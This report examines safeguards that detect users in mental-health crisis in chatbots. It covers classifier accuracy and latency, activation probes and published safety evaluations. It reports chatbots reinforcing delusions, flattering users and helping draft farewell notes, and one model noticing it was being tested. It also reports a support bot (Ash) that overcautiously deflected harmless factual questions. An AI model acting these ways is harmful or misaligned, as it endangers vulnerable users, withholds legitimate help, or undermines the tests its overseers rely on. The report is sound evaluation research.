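Results for two general filters varied even more between the datasets. OpenAI's moderation model caught 41.9% of the crises in Verily's messages and 88.2% in NVIDIA's, while NVIDIA's filter caught 75.9% and 90.7%. Much of that difference arises because neither filter is meant to cover all of Verily's categories. The OpenAI model caught less than 10% of one type of crisis. A developer who relies on a general filter may therefore protect suicidal users reasonably well but offer almost no protection to people with other problems.

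### The same classifier when risk is rare

MindGuard's false-positive rate of 3.1% would produce many false alarms in ordinary traffic, where few messages are risky. The table shows how MindGuard 8B would classify 10,000 user messages at 90% recall, first if risky messages were as common as in its test and then if they were one in a thousand.

| | 3.7% of messages risky | 0.1% of messages risky |
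|---|---:|---:|
| Risky messages | 370 | 10 |
| True alarms | 333 | 9 |
| Missed | 37 | 1 |
| False alarms | 299 | 310 |
| Precision | 53% | 2.8% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but the true alarms fall from 333 to 9 while the false alarms hardly change. Even a rate of one in a thousand is high for a general chatbot, since OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

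For half the alarms in the right-hand column to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one false alarm in the test's 1,092 safe messages. A developer can't use a test of this size to distinguish a classifier that good from one several times worse, and would need tens of thousands of labeled safe messages to do so.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each harmless message had a separate 3.1% chance of triggering one, a harmless conversation of 17 messages, about the average length in the test, would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure is probably lower, since a few dark conversations are likely to produce most of the false alarms. But the people in those conversations are grieving or depressed, and may be the users least able to disregard a misplaced warning.

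Nelson and colleagues did a similar calculation for a setting in which 2% of messages are crises. If Verily's filter performed as well as it did on Verily's own messages, its precision would be 71.6%. With its error rates on the NVIDIA messages, the same arithmetic gives about 12%. OpenAI's moderation model would reach 89.5% on the Verily messages, but only because it flags so few messages, and it misses more than half the crises. Nelson and colleagues conclude that their filter should screen messages for human reviewers instead of acting on its own. Human review is feasible in a clinic but not at ChatGPT's scale.

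### Checking the reply, and testing a finished product

MindGuard and Verily's filter both score what the user writes. A classifier can also score the chatbot's answer, which is the only way it can catch a lethal dose in a reply to an innocent-looking question. Scoring answers seems harder. *BabelSafe* (2026) tests general safety classifiers against rules from regulations in several languages. The paper's own 7B classifier caught 99% of the plainly forbidden requests but only 49% of the forbidden replies. The researchers deliberately wrote borderline replies, and human raters also agreed with the labels less often on replies than on requests.

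Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to make such checks easier to inspect. Two trainee clinical psychologists settled on four rules, one of which requires a reply to someone in crisis to include a recognized crisis resource. A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the exchange, a text search looks for the numbers 988 and 911, and a program applies the rules. When the model can't determine a fact, the program assumes the more dangerous answer.

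The researchers compared the rule system with the same language model acting directly as a judge. The rule system had a false crisis alarm rate of 48.1%, against 28.4% for the judge. But the judge flagged 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource when they already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model a plain factual question about those 55 replies, it found the resource in 54.

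Small changes in wording also had large effects. After a revision, the rule system blocked 16% of replies to 500 borderline health prompts, up from 6%. At least four of seven other safety classifiers had judged each of these prompts harmless. The clinicians' changes to the rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks, and rewording the factual questions accounted for the rest. A developer who changes a prompt-based classifier therefore has to repeat all the tests, much as they would after retraining a chatbot.

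Unlike these experiments, a 2026 study by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a safeguard that the public was using. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (cited in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*), examined ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. When users express suicidal thoughts, the chatbot shows a banner reading "Help is available" with a link to crisis hotlines, according to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*. The researchers wrote 60 medical cases and varied the circumstances of each to get 960 responses.

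AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that patients with suicidal thoughts were less likely to get a crisis intervention banner if they had named a method of self-harm. Yet clinicians treat a chosen method as a sign of greater risk. This failure would not show up in a single recall figure, because a safeguard can catch most people with suicidal thoughts and still miss the ones closest to acting. The test scored the whole product from the outside, so it can't show which component failed.

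### Four times to run a check

A classifier also takes time to run, and the delay depends on when it does its work.

The simplest arrangement is to check the user's message before the main model starts writing. This lets the system block or reroute before anything appears on the screen, but every user waits for the check, including the vast majority who don't need it.

The check can also run alongside the main model. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of models that work on encrypted text, every classifier finished before the main model had written its 200-token reply (tokens are word fragments). The classifiers added no waiting time, though they used memory and computation on a second processor. Processing encrypted text is slow, so the classifiers had plenty of time. An ordinary chatbot shows its words as it writes them, so the developer has to delay the start of the reply until the check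 is done or risk having to withdraw words the user has already seen.

A streaming check, which Anthropic's newer classifiers use, follows the reply as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a classifier that scores the reply a few tokens at a time, together with the user's message. Such a classifier could allow a general explanation of sleeping pills and stop the reply if a dangerous quantity appeared. It can't retract sentences the person has already read, and a reply that breaks off midway may upset someone in distress.

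A check that runs after the reply is complete has the most information available. If the system hides the reply until then, the user has to wait for the whole reply to be generated. If the reply is already on the screen, the check causes no delay, but it can only add a banner or alert a human reviewer.

### How long a check takes

Published times for one classifier check range from about 9 milliseconds to more than 13 seconds. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports about 9 milliseconds for Meta's small Llama Prompt Guard 2 on an H100, a fast NVIDIA processor, and more than 57 for Llama Guard 3. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 milliseconds for a 1B classifier and 68 for an 8B one when they give a verdict directly. *BabelSafe* used an older A100 processor with ordinary software and measured 110 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 8B, 330 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard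 8B and 13.3 seconds for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B.

Yet *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 25 milliseconds for the 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is six times as large. The researchers submitted all their test prompts together, so the processor worked on many at once, and they reported the time per prompt. That figure helps estimate what each check costs a company with heavy traffic, but it doesn't show how long one person waits.

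Most of the delay comes from reasoning, because a model generates text one token at a time. gpt-oss-safeguard 120B wrote an average of 137 tokens per check, compared with about 15 for *RealGuard*'s direct classifiers. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which free reasoning made a classifier take 170.7% longer, while limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the extra time to 34.9%. A developer can also have the classifier write its explanation after the verdict. *Protect* (2025) describes a classifier that gives its verdict in a median of 65 milliseconds, then writes the explanation while the system is already acting on the verdict.

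A time budget for the question about sleeping pills shows when these differences matter. Suppose the chatbot takes half a second to produce its first word and eight seconds to finish. These two times are invented, but the times for the checks come from *BabelSafe*. The fast check is Qwen3Guard 8B, the model MindGuard 8B is built on, and the reasoning check is gpt-oss-safeguard 20B.

| Arrangement | First word appears after | Reply complete after |
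|---|---:|---:|
| No check | 0.5 s | 8.0 s |
| Fast check before the reply | 0.8 s | 8.3 s |
| Fast check alongside, opening held back | 0.5 s | 8.0 s |
| Fast check of the hidden finished reply | 8.3 s | 8.3 s |
| Reasoning check before the reply | 13.8 s | 21.3 s |
| Reasoning check alongside, reply held back | 13.3 s | 13.3 s |

Few people would notice the fast check, even if it ran first. MindGuard also reads the earlier conversation, so in a long chat it would be slower than the table shows, though better software and a newer processor would speed it up. With the reasoning check, a person in distress might leave during the 13 seconds of silence. Farinhas and colleagues rule out large reasoning classifiers for real-time use for this reason, and the larger ones weren't more accurate in their test.

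### Cascades

In a cascade, a fast classifier screens every message with a low threshold and sends only the flagged ones to a slower classifier. If MindGuard 8B did the screening at 95% recall and one message in a thousand was risky, it would flag about 5.5% of messages. Running the slower reasoning check on only those messages would cut the average checking time from 13.3 seconds to about 1.1 seconds.

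But the fast classifier flags nearly everyone at risk, so people in crisis would wait 13 seconds, longer than the average, while almost everyone else got an immediate answer. A developer can avoid this by showing the banner as soon as the fast classifier flags someone and using the slow one only for decisions such as blocking a reply. A cascade also can't catch anyone the first classifier misses.

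The savings in computation are large. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first version, estimated the added computation by counting the tokens each classifier would read and write on 1,000 real exchanges from Claude.ai. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that version added 23% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. Their first redesign, the streaming classifier described above, was more accurate but used 50% more computation than the system they compared it with.

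They then put a classifier about a third as expensive in front of an updated version of the main one, and it passed on roughly a tenth of exchanges. The total cost fell by a factor of 5.4. Newer models and better software alone account for a factor of 3, so the cascade cut the remaining cost by less than half. The screening stage now made up 77% of the total cost because it ran on every exchange.

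Anthropic built these classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so their accuracy is of little use in predicting how well a classifier would detect crises. Their costs are more useful for estimating what a crisis classifier would cost, because cost depends mostly on the size of the classifier and how often it runs.

### Probes that read the main model's activations

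The next saving came from replacing the screening classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a very small classifier that takes those numbers as its input instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

risk score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train one, researchers run labeled conversations through the main model, record the activations and adjust the weights until risky conversations score high and harmless ones low. Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word would not set off an alarm.

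The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has to compute anyway. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27B model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4B classifier needs about 8 billion. Their final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. It uses 3.5% as much computation as the older system in their comparison. If that older system still added the 23% reported for the first version, the new one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. Extracting the activations and synchronizing with the main model also take time, which *ADTGuard* (2026), a study of a similar safeguard, includes in the delay along with the safeguard's own arithmetic.

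Google reached a similar design for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that passed uncertain cases to a Gemini model made fewer errors than the Gemini model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. This matters for people in distress because a probe that averages over a whole conversation can miss one alarming sentence among thousands of harmless ones. The researchers therefore designed probes that keep the strongest signals instead. These did better on long texts, but inputs such as multi-turn conversations and deliberate attempts at evasion remained a problem.

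Evidence on probes for self-harm is thin. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained linear probes on four small models, using social media posts. The best AUROC was 0.97 on a dataset with clear-cut labels and 0.82 on one with more figurative language. On the harder dataset, the probes tended to miss self-harm posts that used metaphors or pop-culture references. They also raised false alarms over mental health campaigns and descriptions of someone else's crisis, so a probe, like a keyword filter, could wrongly flag a message from a worried sister.

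Probes share features of both approaches. By the definitions used here, a probe is an external classifier because it produces a score and triggers an action outside the main model. But its input is the main model's activations as it processes the conversation. A probe can catch a failure in which the activations indicate that a user is in danger but the model still writes a cheerful answer. If nothing in the activations distinguishes a veiled goodbye from an ordinary one, both the model and the probe will miss it. A developer also has to train a new probe for each new version of the chatbot, but can keep using the same text classifier.

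This dependence should make a probe and its model miss some of the same cases, but nobody in these studies measured that overlap. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with text classifiers on attempted jailbreaks. The probe's scores agreed less with those of a text classifier than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. This supports the theoretical case for pairing different mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a probe identifies the people whom the chatbot's own judgment fails.

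### The price of a slower answer

Trained-in judgment needs no separate check, so a chatbot that has learned to recognize danger answers the pill question in the same eight seconds as one that hasn't. The developer bears the extra cost during training. Reasoning before answering does add a delay. At a hypothetical but ordinary speed of 50 tokens a second, 137 tokens of reasoning would take almost three seconds, and reasoning models often write far more than that. Routing also adds the detector's running time, unless the detector runs alongside the chatbot.

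A small classifier is much faster than a reasoning model but no faster than a model that answers directly. Adding a classifier to a model that answers directly is therefore justified only if it detects people in crisis whom the model would fail.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI stopped automatically choosing a model for people on its free and $5 plans and gave them all GPT-5.2 Instant, its fastest and cheapest option at the time. As a result, their conversations were no longer passed to a slower model when they showed signs of distress. Gizmodo describes the change as a way to save money. OpenAI justified it by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat its reasoning models on most safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance. Without routing, these users' protection depended on how accurately such benchmarks measured the safety of the model's own answers.

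## Laboratory tests of the model's own answers

To measure a model's own judgment, a tester has to switch off the protections around it. OpenAI and Anthropic both test new models this way and publish the results in a system card, a document describing the model and its behavior in safety tests. The scores roughly indicate how much is left for a classifier to catch.

### The newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which simulated users in distress hold long conversations with the model. Earlier tests scored a single reply within a fixed dialogue. In the new test, the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so one poor reply can lead to a worse one, as it could with a real person. OpenAI designed these users to provoke bad answers. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three subjects tested (mental health, emotional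 reliance and self-harm).

This test measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. A model that scored 98% would break a policy about once in 50 replies. If violations were independent, it would have a 33% chance of breaking a policy at least once in a conversation with 20 replies. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that chance, but a score per message will still usually be higher than a score per conversation.

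OpenAI also tested conversations that show only when read as a whole that a user may intend self-harm or violence. GPT-6 Astra improved on every set of these. It also improved in all six categories of a test for users under 18, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders. But OpenAI ran that test with its protections for teenagers in place, and the model applies its stricter training only when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The scores therefore don't show how the model responds to a 13-year-old whom the system takes for an adult.

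A model may also recognize that a user is simulated. In a simulation of coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the real work on which OpenAI based the simulation. Coding is very different from a conversation about suicide, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than with the public.

Good results for one version may not carry over to the next. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September 2026, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt. Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2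 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

The broadest independent test also covers Google's models. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. On average, each user had about four conversations with each version, of about 20 messages each. Automated judges graded the models for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

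The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Training has clearly improved these answers, but a person with delusions is still much safer with some new models than with others. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so failure rates in ordinary use should be lower.

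Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes to loved ones. A classifier might do better here, since Anthropic's crisis banner is meant to appear for fiction about suicide too.

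Most testers reach a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, which lacks some of the safeguards in a consumer app. Transluce had special access to compare the two and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. Tests through the API are therefore a reasonable guide to what a chatbot writes to the public, at least for current models. Transluce could test older models only through the API because they are no longer in the apps. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Transluce was grading, gave it anonymized information about real conversations, but it has published its transcripts and grades for others to check.

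### One message, a whole conversation and a bad start

Tests that Anthropic ran on Claude in late 2025 show how much a score depends on the kind of test. In the simplest test, Claude received a single artificial message, written by Anthropic, with no earlier conversation. Some messages were clearly dangerous, such as a person in crisis asking for methods of self-harm. Others were harmless, such as a question about research on suicide prevention, or ambiguous, including fiction and indirect expressions of distress.

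Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly dangerous messages and refused 0.075% of the harmless ones, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic gave no percentage for the ambiguous messages, a group that would include the question about sleeping pills.

In the multi-turn test, the user gradually shares more. Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers crisis resources without being overbearing, and whether it avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these scenarios. The other 14% can include overly cautious replies, so it does not measure how often Claude gave dangerous advice.

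For the third test, Anthropic used real conversations in which users had told older Claude models about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles. The users had shared these conversations through the feedback button, and the older models had sometimes responded badly. Anthropic had a newer model continue the conversations from the middle, a technique called prefilling. The newer model reads the older model's replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction.

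| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One clearly dangerous message | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenario | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Older conversation continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The single-message test barely separates the three models. Opus 4.1 did almost as well on it as its successor, but failed 44% of the multi-turn scenarios and 64% of the older conversations. Anthropic attributes part of the multi-turn improvement to the newer models being better at acknowledging a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them, a skill that a model has little chance to show when it answers one isolated message.

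Opus 4.5 scored five percentage points higher on the prefilled older conversations than in the multi-turn scenarios, although Anthropic considers prefilling the harder test. The gap is hard to interpret because the two tests use different conversations, and the multi-turn test checks for several kinds of mistake over a longer exchange.

Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.7% of the dangerous messages but in only 73% of these inherited conversations. A model that takes over a conversation through routing faces a similar difficulty, so a developer who wants to route people in distress to a better model should test that model on conversations that are already going badly.

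### Recovering from flattery

Anthropic tested sycophancy in two ways, with very different results. In one, a Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges, another model graded the replies, and people checked some of the grades. The 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. These percentages are relative to Opus 4.1, so they don't show how often any of the models failed.

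In the other test, Anthropic again used prefilling, this time with older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, in 37%. Unlike in the suicide and self-harm test, Anthropic had not selected conversations with inappropriate replies, so some may have needed no correction, and the rates don't show how often users were harmed. Anthropic still saw significant room for improvement.

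Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive in testing, so it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 therefore recovered worst from conversations full of agreement, although it recovered best from conversations about suicide. For a user whose delusions a chatbot has been confirming for weeks, the ability to recover from agreement matters more. A crisis classifier may not help that user either, since some, such as MindGuard, have no category for psychosis.

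### OpenAI's scores before and after retraining

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 that it had trained to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI measured the improvement with an automated test that scored the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three subjects. It also estimated the change in real ChatGPT traffic and had clinicians compare the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o.

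| | Automated test score, before and after | Fall in failures on that test | Fall in failures in real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians saw a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the automated test suggests. Part of the difference may be that they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which may not have been as bad as the August version of GPT-5 used as the baseline in the automated test. The traffic figure for suicide and self-harm doesn't measure the model alone, since OpenAI introduced other safeguards over the same period.

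The choice of test conversations also inflates the change. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies, so a low score for the old model was expected. Chance also contributes, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a tester collects prompts that a model failed once, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and the same model would do better on a second attempt without any retraining. Because OpenAI selected the conversations this way, the remaining failure rates of 3% to 9% are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns.

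The automated scores also measure less than their description suggests. OpenAI presented them as the share of replies that complied with the behavior it wanted. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explains that other language models graded each reply by checking that it contained nothing the company's policies forbid. A cold reply that offered no help could pass such a check. In the same addendum, OpenAI reports that the score for the self-harm intent category rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, a much smaller change than for psychosis, where the old model had done far worse.

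OpenAI built another set of long conversations, based on real situations, that were especially likely to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in them. This is encouraging because OpenAI had previously had trouble with long conversations, but the company chose the conversations and wrote the policies by which it judged the replies.

### Obvious danger and quieter signs

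Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reported in May 2026 how six major models performed on tests that clinicians built for Mpathic, a company in Seattle. The suicide benchmark contains 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, which 50 licensed clinicians designed to include both open and subtle expressions of risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness. Mpathic also singled out GPT-5.2 for consistently avoiding harmful responses.

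The models generally handled explicit suicide risk well, but nearly all struggled with less obvious signs. They did worse on Mpathic's second benchmark, about eating disorders, where a user might present the illness as dieting, discipline or fitness. They might, for example, ask for help planning a 500-calorie-a-day diet. A model geared toward helpfulness will tend to accept the user's goal, but in these cases the goal itself is dangerous. Mpathic co-founder Danielle Schlosser told Axios that the quality of advice also tends to decline in longer conversations.

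Leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice on these conversations, so it benefits if they believe their models need more work. But its findings agree with Anthropic's and Transluce's, which also show that models do best when the danger is obvious. Its findings also agree with results for cheaper models. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp very rarely reply harmfully to someone in crisis, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast do so much more often, but all five handle indirect or ambiguous signs of crisis poorly and tend to fall back on stock phrases.

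*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. This is consistent with Transluce's finding that newer models refer people to human support more often than older ones did, since newer models may still do so too rarely.

The choice between safeguards depends heavily on which of these failures is more common. If a chatbot recognizes that someone is suicidal but omits the helpline, even a simple classifier that triggers a banner can supply it. If a chatbot helps someone with anorexia plan a diet, a crisis classifier will help only if it can detect an eating disorder from a question about calories, and the classifiers described earlier either had no category for eating disorders or had been trained mostly on obvious cases. Classifiers are therefore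 best at covering the missing helpline, which is also the easiest mistake to correct in training.

### When caution is the failure

Ash is a chatbot built for mental health support. When researchers gave it self-harm prompts from a benchmark, with no added pretext, it gave harmful answers in 0.4% of cases, compared with 29% for GPT-5.2. This suggests that a developer can train or design a chatbot to be far safer than a general-purpose one on the same prompts.

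The result for GPT-5.2 seems to conflict with Mpathic's praise for the same model, most likely because the two tests measured different things. A clinician playing a patient reveals distress over several messages, whereas a benchmark prompt may be a direct request for dangerous information. The criteria for a harmful answer may also differ between the tests. Developers should not cite either result as a measure of the model's overall safety.

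Ash had a low rate of harmful answers, but it rarely gave a direct answer even to low-risk factual questions. It might have responded to a student's question about how common suicide is in a certain country by asking about her feelings. A chatbot that answered nothing would have a harmful answer rate of zero, so a low rate cannot show good judgment unless the tester also measures how the chatbot treats harmless questions.

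How much this caution matters depends on the product. People who open Ash presumably expect to talk about their feelings and can look up statistics elsewhere. A general chatbot also serves nurses, novelists and parents worried about a child, and similar caution would make it much less useful to them. It could also drive away someone in distress who starts with a factual question to see how the chatbot will react.

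Anthropic's 0.075% rate of refusing harmless messages and MindGuard's 3.1% false-positive rate measure different mistakes, since a false positive may only show a banner rather than withhold an answer. Anthropic's figure also leaves out milder forms of caution, so a model that answered every question but added a warning and a helpline to each answer would have a refusal rate of zero.

OpenAI evaluates its models for both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. It found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors, refused fewer harmless ones, and was less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. Lowering a classifier's threshold cannot reduce both kinds of mistake, but better training or a better classifier can.

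A model can also err by saying too much. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 refused very few harmless requests but sometimes wrote replies that were longer and more detailed than desirable in harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous for someone who will do it anyway. Such a reply might tell a vulnerable person more than they should know, even if it contains no forbidden sentence.

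### What counts as a good answer

Every score so far depends on someone's idea of a good reply. Most tests have concentrated on emergencies, where that idea is often simple enough to write down. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that this focus, along with the use of broad criteria fixed in advance, has left a gap in knowledge of other mental health conversations. The company developed the benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to cover ordinary stress, difficult relationships and support for other people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, includes the benchmark alongside the simulated conversations with users in distress.

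Experts can disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking to a user in an emergency. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models in 2025. Claude and Grok 3 usually invited the user to continue the conversation, and the other four rarely or never did. Continuing may help someone feel supported until they can reach a person. But a chatbot can do little to keep anyone safe, so it may be more responsible for it to end the conversation by firmly directing the user to a crisis service. Sentio concluded that more research was needed to know which approach reduces risk.

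A test has to reward one of these responses or leave the issue unscored. Claude will do well if a benchmark rewards inviting further conversation, and the other four models will do well if it rewards ending the exchange, but neither result would show which of them protects people better.

OpenAI describes its clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% as fair, but some of it is due to chance. If the clinicians approved of half the replies, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. The usual correction for chance is:

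corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved of 70% of the replies, chance agreement would be 58%, and the result would fall to between 0.31 and 0.45. The psychologists who labeled users' messages for MindGuard reached 0.57 on a similar measure. Experts may therefore find it harder to agree on what a chatbot should have written than on whether a person is at risk. That would be a disadvantage for trained-in judgment, which depends on labels of what a chatbot should have written, while a classifier of users' messages needs only labels of whether a person is at risk.

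Researchers at Stanford have also found that experts disagree when they rate chatbots' replies. How this affects training depends on why they disagree. Suppose each reply has one correct verdict, and each clinician independently finds it with the same probability. Agreement of 74% would then mean each clinician is right about 85% of the time. A majority vote among three would be right about 94% of the time, so a developer could get good training labels by paying for more ratings.

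More ratings do not help if the clinicians disagree about how to treat someone in crisis. One psychiatrist may want every reply to end with a referral, while another believes that a hurried referral feels like rejection and makes the person stop talking. A majority vote records which view was more common on the panel. The model then learns that view as the correct answer, and a different panel would have produced a different model. The model may also learn to satisfy both sides with stock phrases, adding the same invitation to keep talking and the same helpline to every reply.

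A developer can settle such disputes with a written policy, as OpenAI does with its taxonomies. Raters who follow the same rule will agree more often, and the model's behavior will become more consistent. But this agreement shows only that the raters understood the rule. To find out whether the rule is good, researchers would have to follow people after the conversation and compare their outcomes, which none of these tests does.

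## Tests of how much of the conversation each safeguard sees

Some classifiers read the whole conversation, and a chatbot that has all of today's chat may have nothing from last week's. People who favor trained-in judgment often argue that the main model has context a classifier lacks, but this is true only of some systems.

A safeguard can have up to four levels of context. When a user asks how many sleeping pills she can take at once, the narrowest level is that message alone. The second is the conversation so far, including her remark ten messages earlier that she has been giving her things away. The third is earlier conversations, which the safeguard would need if she had made that remark in a different chat last week. The fourth is facts about her that she may never have typed, such as that she is 13.

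| | Current message | Conversation so far | Earlier conversations | Facts about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message classifier | Yes | No | No | No |
| MindGuard | Yes | Yes | No | Only if mentioned in the chat |
| Chatbot without memory | Yes | Yes | No | Only if mentioned in the chat |
| ChatGPT with safety summaries | Yes | Yes | Short notes, in rare cases | Stated or estimated age |

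### Classifiers that read the conversation

MindGuard, which raised the fewest false alarms in the comparison of crisis classifiers, scores only the user's latest message but uses everything before it as context. If a user writes in a private code, a classifier couldn't interpret the message without the user's earlier explanation of the code. MindGuard would at least have that explanation if it came in the same chat.

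Farinhas and colleagues trained MindGuard on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, so its accuracy in much longer chats is uncertain. The model that labeled the training messages was given everything the user wrote, including later messages, whereas MindGuard has to judge each message as it arrives. Such labels may teach a classifier to recognize early signs of a crisis, but may also teach it to flag messages that nobody could yet have known were dangerous.

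Within one conversation, then, the developer chooses how much context a safeguard sees. Screening single messages takes less computation than reading the history, but the safeguard can't use the earlier remark about giving things away when it judges a later message.

Accounting for earlier conversations is harder. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that MindGuard does not track risk across sessions and may miss patterns that emerge gradually. A clinician who sees a patient every week can notice several small changes, even when no single change would justify action.

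### What a new chat erases

The main model has the same problem. *Claude*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, describes tests on accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. The testers used Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. Within a conversation, Claude used context well and tended to connect an innocent-looking question with earlier signs of distress.

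That protection often disappeared when a tester opened a new chat. In one example, a tester showed signs of suicidal thoughts and then asked about harmful substances. Claude refused and gave crisis resources, but it answered when the tester asked again in a new chat. Claude remembered some things between chats, but its memory had gaps on safety even with the memory features on.

When testers avoided saying how old they were, Claude assumed they were teenagers and answered more cautiously, but these restrictions also disappeared in a new chat. Claude keeps an editable profile of each user, so a teenager can delete their age or a sensitive conversation from it and may then get less restricted answers.

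### Notes from earlier conversations

OpenAI tried to close this gap in May 2026 with what it calls safety summaries. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

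If last week's remark about giving things away had led to such a note, ChatGPT could read it together with today's question about pills. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes, for example by calming the conversation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting safer alternatives. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional dependence.

This method combines an outside component with trained-in judgment. The model that writes the notes adds to what ChatGPT reads but does not show a banner or block a reply, so ChatGPT still has to decide what to write. As in routing, the two parts work in sequence. The method works well only if the note includes the important remark and ChatGPT has learned how to use it.

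OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations, and reported these relative improvements:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

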